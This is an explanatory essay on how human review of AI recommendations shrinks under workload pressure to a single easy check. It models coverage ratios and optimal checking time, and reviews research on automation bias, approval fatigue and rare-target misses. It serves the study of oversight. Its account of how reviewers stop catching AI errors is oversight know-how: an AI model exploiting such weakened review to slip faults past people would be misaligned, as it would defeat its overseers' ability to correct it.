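# When human review of AI recommendations shrinks to one easy check

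## What reviewing an AI recommendation involves, and how the review shrinks

In human review of AI recommendations, an AI system proposes a decision and a person must accept or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals use this kind of review for diagnoses, social media companies for removing posts, software firms for changing code, and armies for choosing targets. The approval step is the point at which the person must decide.

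The information the AI supplies at that point varies considerably. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of software that analyses a CT scan of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A doctor interprets both the image and the software's flag, and the decision determines whether the patient is treated. Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, gives its user less information. In its manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or modifies a file, and the user can approve with a click, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some platforms let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for simple confirmation or return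 control to a person, who may change the details of an action or add context before it runs.

Before approving an AI recommendation, the reviewer is supposed to answer certain questions about it, each of which is a criterion, or check. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when the risks call for it. They measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the frequency or severity of harm. They add that people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to stop it. On their account, a reviewer's approval has no value as oversight unless the reviewer could have noticed a fault.

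### A benefits agency with 600 cases a day

A hypothetical benefits agency uses an AI system that makes 600 recommendations a day to stop or continue a payment, citing a document and a rule to justify each one. A reviewer sees each recommendation beside the claimant's file. The recommendation takes effect when the reviewer approves it, so a wrong approval can leave a household without rent money or continue payments to someone who no longer qualifies. The reviewer's instructions list five checks.

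| Check | Time per file | Wrong recommendations a day that it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The name and address match the file | 10 seconds | 1 |
| (b) The recommendation cites a document | 30 seconds | 2 |
| (c) The cited rule applies to the case | 2 minutes | 6 |
| (d) The document contains what the AI reports from it | 5 minutes | 12 |
| (e) Nothing else in the file points the other way | 4 minutes 20 seconds | 9 |

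The full check of one file takes 12 minutes. Thirty of the 600 recommendations, or 5%, are wrong, and to keep the arithmetic simple, each has a single fault that only one of the checks exposes. In a type (d) fault, the AI might cite a bank statement as proof of £20,000 in savings when the balance is £2,000. The name is right, the document exists, and the savings rule applies to the claimant, so the recommendation passes (a), (b) and (c). In a type (e) fault, the £20,000 balance might be correct, but a letter three pages further into the file shows that the claimant has since spent the money on a funeral.

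If files arrive faster than the reviewers can complete all five checks, the reviewers face throughput pressure, which is pressure to decide more items in a period than the full review allows. They may drop one check after another until they make only (a). Checklist collapse (not an established term in the literature) is this shrinking of a review from several intended criteria to one that is easy to see. The criterion that reviewers still apply is the surviving check. In the best-known military case, Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by an AI system named Lavender, chiefly to confirm that the target was a man.

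From outside, the agency's review looks much as it did before. The reviewer still opens and looks at every file, records a decision, and occasionally sends one back.

### Catch rate, false rejection and the approval rate

Two rates measure how well a reviewer tells right recommendations from wrong ones. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects. The false rejection rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate is much use alone, since an official who rejected all 600 files would catch all 30 wrong recommendations but also reject the 570 right ones. Gaube and colleagues include both in their most demanding form of effective oversight, in which people override faulty output and leave good output alone.

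The approval rate is the easiest number to collect, but it is a poor guide because perfect review and almost no review differ by less than five percentage points. A perfect reviewer at the agency rejects 30 files and approves 570, or 95%. A reviewer who makes only check (a) rejects one file and approves 599, or 99.8%, with a catch rate of 1 in 30. A reviewer who makes the first three checks approves 98.5% and still misses 21 of the 30 errors.

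An approval rate of exactly 95% would not be reassuring either. A reviewer who rejected 30 files at random would have the same rate, but would catch only one or two errors on an average day. If the AI made no mistakes, the right approval rate would be 100%.

The approval rate is informative only when compared with the AI's true error rate. If the agency knows that 30 recommendations are wrong and sees 599 approvals, then at least 29 wrong ones went through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, similarly infers that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing. This inference requires enough cases, though. At an error rate of 5%, a batch of 20 files has a better than one in three chance of containing no errors, so approving all of them may be correct.

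An agency often learns its AI's error rate from the reviewers' rejections. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines *V* as the number of items, *p* as the probability that an item contains an error, and *d* as the probability that the review detects it. The agency observes *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp*(1 − *d*). For a reviewer who makes only check (a), *V* is 600, *p* is 0.05 and *d* is 1/30, so the agency sees one error a day and misses 29. If the agency judged the AI by its rejections, it would conclude that the AI errs once in 600 cases, when it actually errs once in 20. A worse review therefore makes the AI look more accurate, which makes it easier to argue that so much reviewing is unnecessary.

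Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the assistant's permission prompts. That rate doesn't show how often users catch a dangerous command, because most of the commands are probably harmless, as the company itself says. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that measured the catch rate directly, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the result while arguing for an automated replacement for the prompts, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they may have cared less than people with something to lose.

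### How a narrow check differs from no check

Rubber-stamping is approval with no check at all. It is the limit towards which checklist collapse tends, and the two are easy to run together because at the agency they differ by a single caught error a day. Naito keeps similar patterns apart. When reviewers have more work than time, he writes, they approve or reject some submissions in batches with little or no examination, and they judge others by signals other than content, such as the applicant's affiliation or reputation. Judging by signals has a cost of its own, which falls on people who lack the favourable signal. (At the agency, a claimant who has just moved house gets a second look, and a claimant whose bank statement the AI misread does not.)

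The difference also matters to anyone trying to find out whether a review is real. An honest rubber-stamper will admit to not looking, but a reviewer who makes only check (a) can truthfully say they look at every file, can point to files they have sent back, and will pass any test that happens to use wrong addresses.

People can check an AI's work and still miss the fault, as an experiment on programmers shows. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a stated requirement but passed the supplied automatic checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that those checks covered only basic functionality. In one task, the code was meant to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored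 refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The study yielded 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In only six did the participant rely on the automatic checks alone, which is the nearest thing here to rubber-stamping. In 23, the participant added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, the participant tested something the task required. Of these tests, 35 produced evidence of the defect, though in five cases the participant did not see what the evidence meant. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the solution was correct at four or five out of five.

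Dissanayake and colleagues' result shows that reviewers can spend effort on checks that could never have found the fault, and that their own confidence is little indication of whether they have done so. How often this happens depends heavily on the fault. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. The result does not measure checklist collapse, because the study was not designed to examine reviewers with a queue and participants decided for themselves when to move on.

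Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that official policies agree that rubber-stamping is not meaningful oversight but provide no standard for deciding what is. They are therefore little help in judging a review in which the reviewer makes only one check out of five.

Researchers have several names for reviews that have lost their substance. Naito calls oversight "nominal" once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can examine. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "oversight saturation" for when AI agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. They note that it can set in silently, long before any particular failure gets through. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability scheme for applications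 built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" review with substantive review. None of these terms distinguishes a review that still checks one criterion from a review that checks nothing, even though the kind of error that gets through is predictable in the first case.

### Fatigue, automation bias and the older research

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when people see many warnings and few of them matter. When the interruptions are an AI agent's requests for permission, it is called approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it by comparing a safeguard that asks the user to approve five actions with one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the user is ready to click through a malicious one, so more oversight produces a worse outcome. The paper's results come from modelling, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment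 behaved similarly. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can cause checklist collapse, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The testers were already missing more than 80% of dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. At the benefits agency, even a rested reviewer with one minute per file would have to drop checks (c), (d) and (e).

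The worry that people cannot keep watch over a machine long predates current AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in industrial plants and on flight decks whose work automation had reduced to monitoring. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Managers used to require a written log to keep operators alert, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Her deeper objection was that the operator had been given an impossible task. The company installs the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator cannot retrace the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

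Part of this applies to the approval step. A recorded click is the modern form of the log, and without the slow checks, the reviewer judges only whether the recommendation "seems acceptable". But the benefits reviewer has one advantage over Bainbridge's operator. A person can properly compare a bank statement with a summary of it in five minutes, so the task is impossible only if the reviewer doesn't have that time.

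Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance on the system. A reviewer with this bias may open the bank statement, see £2,000 and approve the recommendation anyway. In a collapsed review, nobody opens the statement, and even a reviewer who thinks poorly of the AI may skip it. Automation bias and collapsed review overlap, because early researchers also counted a failure to look as automation bias.

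Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes some of the first experiments. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task with 100 events that required a response, and half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Skitka called these misses omission errors. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students made commission errors by following an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct readings were on the same screen and the students knew those readings were always accurate.

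The students with the aid guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith in the machine does not fully explain this. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without the aid. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have had good reason to keep the aid, and would have missed the new kind of error that came with it.

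In a follow-up study, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling participants they must verify what the aid told them, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand lowered commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because students who had been warned about the errors still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average.

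## Working out whether reviewers have time for every check

One division is enough to find out whether reviewers could possibly make every check. Naito states the condition as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of items that arrive in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that one item takes at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available in that period. The coverage ratio, *C*/(*VL*), is the time reviewers have divided by the time the full check of every item would take. If it is below one, reviewers must either leave some items unread or read each one less thoroughly, and in both cases they catch fewer errors.

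Suppose the benefits agency employs eight reviewers, each with five usable hours a day after meetings and correspondence. Together they have 2,400 minutes a day. Fully checking 600 files at 12 minutes each takes 7,200 minutes, so the coverage ratio is one third and reviewers have four minutes per file. The agency would need 24 reviewers to make all five checks on every file.

If the eight reviewers spent their 2,400 minutes giving the full check to 200 files chosen at random, and approved the rest unread, they would catch ten of the 30 wrong recommendations on an average day. They might catch more if they chose the files by risk. If they instead spent four minutes on every file, they could make checks (a), (b) and (c), which together take 2 minutes 40 seconds, and would catch nine. The remaining 80 seconds per file are too short for either (d) or (e).

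Lack of time therefore explains why the agency loses (d) and (e), but not a review that has shrunk to (a) alone, since comparing 600 names and addresses takes only 100 of the 2,400 minutes. Reviewers can't be making the full check on everything if the coverage ratio is below one, but they may still be skipping checks when it is above one.

Both *L* and *C* are easy to get wrong. Naito includes in *L* the work that follows a judgment, such as writing a reasoned rejection. If sending a file back takes 15 minutes, a perfect reviewing team at the agency would spend 450 minutes a day more on its 30 rejections than a team that caught nothing. Paid hours overstate *C* because tired reviewers miss more. Naito suggests plotting daily workload against later evidence of mistakes, such as reversed decisions, and keeping the workload below the point where mistakes begin to rise. Capacity can also shrink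 even if staff numbers don't. Reid and colleagues warn that people who oversee a fast automated process may gradually lose the skills they need to judge its output.

### What growth does to the ratio

Suppose that the load, *V* × *L*, grows by a fraction *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times what it was. If reviewers start with *s* times the time they need and their number stays fixed, the load reaches capacity when (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*, which gives

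*t* = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*).

If managers instead add the same number of reviewers every year, the condition becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*(1 + *at*), where *a* is the yearly addition as a fraction of the original staff. The left side grows exponentially and the right side only linearly, so the load eventually exceeds capacity, however large *s* and *a* are.

The table applies these formulas to an office that starts with twice the reviewer time it needs and whose load grows 30% a year.

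| What the office does | Years until the load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6 |
| Adds 10% of its original staff every year | 3.9 |
| Halves the growth of the load, to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Doubles its staff once | 5.3 |
| Cuts the load once, permanently, by 95% | 14.1 |
| Stops the growth of the load | Never |
| Expands its staff by 30% every year, compounding | Never |

Doubling the staff gives an office 2.6 more years before the load exceeds its capacity, because a load growing at 30% a year doubles in that time. Doubling the staff again adds another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate adds almost as much time as the first doubling without new reviewers, and it adds more in an office with more spare capacity. An office that starts with four times the capacity it needs gains 4.6 years from halving the growth rate but only 2.6 from doubling its staff.

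Naito sorts the usual remedies by this difference. Hiring, training, better tools and AI assistance that speeds reviewers up by a fixed factor all raise the level of capacity. They are worth having, but they only postpone the problem if the load keeps compounding. A cap on the flow of items changes the growth rate.

### Capping the flow

A recent cap on arXiv submissions shows how hard this is in practice. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that arXiv would limit every submitter to two new papers a month from October 1, 2026, as a "stopgap" while it improved its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, a little under 10% a year, and then to 40,363 in September 2026, about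 40% a year. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit. But a limit per person doesn't restrict how many people submit, and it doesn't affect a researcher who posts one paper a month.

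Submitters can also respond to a cap by putting more into each item, so that *V* stays level while *L* rises. Naito cites the European Patent Office, which introduced higher fees in 2008 for applications with many claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent protects). Applicants filed fewer claims but kept the breadth of protection. He therefore proposes combining a limit on submissions with a longer wait for unusually long or complex ones. In his simulation, the combination postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening the review alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to avoid the longer wait within about six years. Naito assumed the ranges for these inputs, since nobody has tried the scheme.

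An organisation can also cap the reviewers' hours and let unfinished work wait. If the benefits agency insisted on the full check, its reviewers would decide 200 files a day and leave 400. After a five-day week, 2,000 files would be waiting, enough for ten working days, and the queue would keep growing. Delay also harms people, such as a claimant whose payment stops until someone confirms it. Naito's case for accepting the queue is that managers can see it and have to decide what to do about it, whereas a review that becomes less thorough looks the same from outside. The agency also has an easier option than a patent office does, because it runs the AI itself and can ask for only 200 recommendations a day.

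### Where the growth result applies

Naito calls his constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis". Nobody has established the workload at which reviewers in a given institution stop reviewing properly, and there is no reason to expect review to fail suddenly when the ratio passes one. The arithmetic behind the growth result is sound, but the result holds only if the load compounds.

Naito expects reviewers to run short of time for every check where anyone can submit work, as in patent offices, courts and academic journals. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of scans depends on a caseload that the hospital controls, and hiring may keep pace with it. He also excludes work that a machine can check, because people then don't have to read every item.

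The benefits agency is more like the hospital. Its number of claimants will not grow by 30% a year, so the table above is a poor forecast for it, but its coverage ratio is already one third. Its load could still grow quickly if managers ran the AI on every payment monthly instead of yearly, or if claimants began using AI to write much longer letters. Software agents are a clearer concern. Reid and colleagues observe that activity in a system of many agents compounds with the number of agents.

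### How long a careful reviewer should look

The full check may not be worth its cost on every item. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should spend on an AI draft by borrowing from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a hidden target, which Bernard Koopman developed in the 1940s. If a draft contains a fault, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

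1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. (*V* here means minutes spent on one draft, not Naito's number of items.) With κ at five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of faults in five minutes and 86% in ten, so each further minute is worth less than the one before.

Let *q* be the share of drafts that are faulty, *R* the minutes needed to repair a fault the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes that someone will eventually spend on a fault the reviewer misses. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains a fault the reviewer has not yet found is *q*e^(−*V*/κ). The next minute finds it with about 1/κ of that chance, and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reviewer should go on until the expected saving from another minute falls to one minute. Solving for *V* gives

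*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

The threshold *q*† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, which means a missed fault takes ten hours to undo. These values put *q*† at about 0.85%. If they held at the benefits agency, where 5% of recommendations are wrong, the best checking time would be just under nine minutes per file. That is less than the full 12 minutes but more than twice the four minutes reviewers have.

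The answer depends heavily on whose losses *c* includes. If the agency counted only the hour its staff would spend correcting a wrong decision, and ignored the household that missed its rent, *c* would be 60 and the threshold 10%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would then seem to need no checking.

Lijo also shows that, as long as the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets through faults at the threshold rate, whatever the AI's error rate. If the agency's AI improved from 5% wrong to 1% wrong, the best checking time would fall from nine minutes to less than one, but 0.85% of files would still go out with a fault. The better AI would save time without making decisions more accurate. Making faults easier to find would improve accuracy, because it lowers κ and therefore the threshold.

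All this assumes the reviewer knows the AI's error rate. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is will stop too soon. In Lijo's example, when the AI's true error rate is above about 8.5%, this reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but counting the extra missed faults turns that saving into a loss of 33.5 minutes. The opposite mistake does much less harm. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times worse than it is wastes about seven minutes per draft. A manager who measures only speed will prefer the over-trusting reviewer, especially if another department deals with the missed faults.

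Over-trust can reinforce itself at the agency, because a thin review makes the AI look more accurate than it is. Check (a) exposes one error a day, an apparent error rate of 0.17%. This is well below the 0.85% threshold, so reviewers would seem justified in not checking at all. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the threshold, the agency would have to check 352 files fully and find no errors. Its eight reviewers could do that in under two days.

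The formula treats every minute of looking as a chance to find any fault, but in a review with separate checks, a reviewer could compare names and addresses for an hour without discovering that the AI misread a bank statement. The nine minutes are enough only if the reviewer spends them on the right checks. The exact results also depend on the shape of the curve. When Lijo tried other curves, the formula for the best checking time failed, but over-trust did not make the work slower or more accurate in any of the 12 comparisons. Lijo's only experiment used AI reviewers, so it is not evidence about people.

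### What happened when patent examiners had less time

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what examiners did when the US Patent Office gave them less time per application. This is evidence about human reviewers, though not about AI recommendations. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it. Granting is also less work, because it requires essentially no justification.

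The office allots examiners fewer hours per application as they rise in pay grade, with each promotion cutting the allotment by roughly 10% to 15%. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours and an examiner at GS-14 had 23.4. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Comparing examiners with themselves rules out the possibility that the people who reach high grades were always more lenient. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners probably didn't just receive better ones.

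Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of applications examiners granted rose by 18.6 percentage points, against an overall grant rate of 68%. Adjusting for years of experience reduced the rise to 10.3 points. Examiners at higher grades also seem to have searched less. The examiner's share of a patent's citations to earlier work, a crude measure of search effort, fell by 5.1 points, or by 2.0 after the same adjustment. Rejections for obviousness, which often require an examiner to combine several earlier documents, made up a smaller share of all rejections.

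Examiners with less time might grant more patents because they reject fewer good applications, so a higher grant rate alone would not prove that their decisions got worse. Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Inventions that examiners patented at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to have received patents in both places than those patented at GS-7. Foreign decisions are an imperfect test of validity, but the result suggests the extra patents were weaker than average.

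Promotion changes more than examiners' time. The last two promotions also give them authority to sign off their own work, so they might grant more because nobody reviews it. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that brought no such authority. Growing experience and higher pay don't explain the pattern well either, because examiners who stayed in one grade kept gaining experience and pay rises, yet their grant rates eventually fell, then jumped at the next promotion. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally scrutinize promoted examiners less, and the data cannot rule this out.

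These patent examiners were trained specialists. Even after losing about half their time, they had ten hours or more per application and still rejected many. The study is good evidence that less time leads to less search and more approvals, but it cannot show what reviewers do with 20 seconds. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner as much time as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 percentage points, which would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. They roughly calculate that the savings on later lawsuits would exceed the cost of the extra examination time.

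## Predicting which check will survive

With a third of the time they need, the benefits agency's reviewers could give each of the five checks a third of its usual time. If that exposed a third of the faults, they would catch ten of the 30 wrong recommendations, while reviewers who keep only check (a) catch one. Research on time pressure, judgment, visual search and incentives helps explain why people drop whole checks instead, and which one they keep. Much of it is about other tasks, such as choosing between gambles, so some findings apply to AI review less certainly than others.

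### How people decide when time runs short

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, recorded what people stop looking at when they have a time limit. Students chose among four gambles, each with the same four possible outcomes but different payoffs. The probabilities and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a screen. A box opened when the student moved the cursor into it, so the computer could log what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Every student made some choices without a time limit and some with one, which was 25 seconds in an experiment with 10 students and 15 seconds in an experiment with 16.

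| Measure | No limit, then 25 seconds | No limit, then 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened per choice | 37.3, then 23.2 | 35.0, then 16.7 |
| Seconds per box | 0.65, then 0.56 | 0.67, then 0.49 |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 31%, then 33% | 37%, then 40% |
| Order of search | No reliable change | Slightly more comparison of all the gambles on one outcome at a time |

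With 25 seconds, students mainly worked faster and looked at less information. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated more on the most likely outcome and began to change their method, although the change in method narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first speed up, then filter out less important information, and change their way of deciding only if the first two responses aren't enough.

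These students still used far more than one cue. Even with only 15 seconds, they opened almost 17 boxes and spent most of their time on outcomes other than the most likely one. Rieskamp and Hoffrage found stronger evidence for one-cue decisions in the three experiments of *Inferences under time pressure* (2008). Participants looked up information on a computerised board and then made a judgment, under time pressure created by either limiting the time or penalising slowness. A lexicographic rule predicted their judgments best when the pressure was high. This rule compares the options on the most important cue and turns to the next cue only if the options tie on the first. When the pressure was low, a formula that weighed all the information predicted best.

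Both sets of experiments help to explain why people narrow their attention, but they predict that people will keep the most important cue, which at the agency would be check (d). The agency probably differs because check (d) takes 30 times as long as check (a), whereas a student could open any box in about the same time. The agency's reviewer also has no second option to compare. When two gambles tie on one outcome, the student has to look at another outcome, but when a file passes check (a), the reviewer already seems to have an answer.

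Starting with the quickest check is reasonable. At the agency, an hour spent on check (a) exposes 0.6 faults on average, compared with 0.4 for (b), 0.3 for (c), 0.24 for (d) and 0.21 for (e). But reviewers who followed this ranking would not stop at (a). They would make the first three checks on all 600 files, then use the remaining 800 minutes to make check (d) on 160 of them. In total, they would catch about 12 of the 30 errors.

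There is less evidence about time pressure on people using AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies. In one, from 2023, participants stayed closer to the AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it, while more time to look at the problem beforehand made them trust their own judgment. The effect depended on the task, and people resisted the AI's suggestions more in spatial reasoning. So having less time can increase reliance on AI, but that result doesn't show which check a reviewer would keep.

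*Queue & AI* (2026) makes a competing prediction. In its mathematical model, every minute a reviewer spends on one AI output delays all the tasks waiting behind it. As the queue grows, the reviewer becomes more selective, using warning signs to choose which outputs to check. The reviewer would then look carefully at a few items and briefly or not at all at the rest, instead of running one quick check on everything. The two patterns can also combine, if reviewers give a full check only to files that fail (a). An agency can tell the patterns apart by how long reviewers spend on each file. Selective review produces a few long reviews among many short ones, while nearly all reviews are short if the process has shrunk to (a).

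Lijo tested a related prediction on AI reviewers, which could check nine figures in draft briefs against company filings. When Lijo told them the true error rate of the AI that wrote the drafts, they checked more as the rate rose, mostly by switching from checking nothing to checking everything. When he told them that errors were ten times rarer than they were, they checked seven fewer figures on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none before. Human reviewers may behave differently, because these reviewers were software with explicit costs in their instructions.

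### Replacing a hard question with an easy one

Kahneman and Frederick (2002) call it attribute substitution when people answer an easier question that comes to mind instead of the hard one they were asked, without noticing the switch. At the agency, the hard question is whether the bank statement supports the recommendation, and the easy one is whether the recommendation looks like a proper one. A reviewer who makes this switch will sincerely report having checked the file, unlike one who knowingly cuts a corner.

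One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had recently had. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66, as if students were judging their whole lives by their love lives. The strength of this effect is doubtful, since the Many Labs 2 replication project failed in 2018 to reproduce a similar result with a question about relationships. The survey is therefore weak support for a prediction about reviewers, though the wider idea that people answer an easier question in place of a harder one doesn't depend on it.

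Some studies of AI advice fit the idea. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which areas influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected others, so they were checking for a tumour under the colour rather than anywhere in the breast. In another 2023 study in the review, people choosing job candidates verified less when a dashboard compressed the information into summary displays. Their decisions were no worse, so less checking doesn't always do measurable harm.

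When an AI writes fluently, plausibility is perhaps the easiest thing to check instead of truth. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions after seeing a language model's answer. Without sources or explanations, they agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers (0.89 minutes against 1.05) and felt more confident about them. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and they warn against generalising from the result. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong answer can seem more plausible than a right one, and that people may then have little reason to slow down.

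Substitution gives a reason to expect that visible checks will outlast hidden ones. Reviewers who see a name at the top of the screen get an easy question and its answer together, but they get neither from a discrepancy in a bank statement they haven't opened.

### Why people miss rare faults

Reviewers may also make a check and still miss the fault because such faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which lists replications with driving hazards, airport baggage and mammograms.

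People could miss rare targets because they become worse at seeing them or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two quantities:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2.

*H* is the share of faulty files a reviewer catches, and *F* is the share of sound files the reviewer wrongly rejects. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the reviewer tells faulty files from sound ones, and the criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to call a file faulty. A reviewer who catches 90% of faulty files and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones has a *d*′ of about 2.56. One who catches 70% and wrongly rejects 2% has almost the same *d*′. The two distinguish faulty files from sound ones about equally well, but the second needs stronger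 evidence before rejecting a file.

Rarity seems mainly to change people's criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme results. The analysis also left out more than half of the eligible comparisons for lack of data.

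The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. Most office reviewers never learn whether they were right, so the shift may be smaller in their work than in laboratory studies. In some experiments where people sort ambiguous items without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to count milder cases as members of the rare category. This could happen more easily when reviewers judge whether a rule applies, as in check (c), than when they compare two addresses.

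Rarity also complicates the prediction that check (a) will survive. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They seemed to give low priority to items they almost never saw. Wrong names and addresses turn up in 1 in 600 agency files (0.17%), so rarity alone would make (a) likely to be neglected early. Reviewers may keep doing (a) because it is easy and visible, yet stop noticing whether the name matches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. The catch rate of 1 in 30 for a review that has shrunk to (a)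 is therefore a best case.

Researchers have studied rare targets and automated aids together most directly in cancer screening. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, report that accurate aids help people find cancers, but that people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when the aids fail. People in those studies use an aid to look for a rare disease. Looking for a rare mistake by the aid itself is a slightly different task, so the effect may not be the same size.

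### Checks that somebody measures

Reviewers also have reasons to favour the checks that their managers can see. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard economic argument for jobs with several duties. In a simple version, a reviewer spends *t*₁ minutes on a measured check and *t*₂ on an unmeasured one. The reviewer gains α₁ from each minute on the first and α₂ from each minute on the second, in pay, praise or freedom from complaints, and the effort costs *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂). The reviewer's net benefit is

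α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂).

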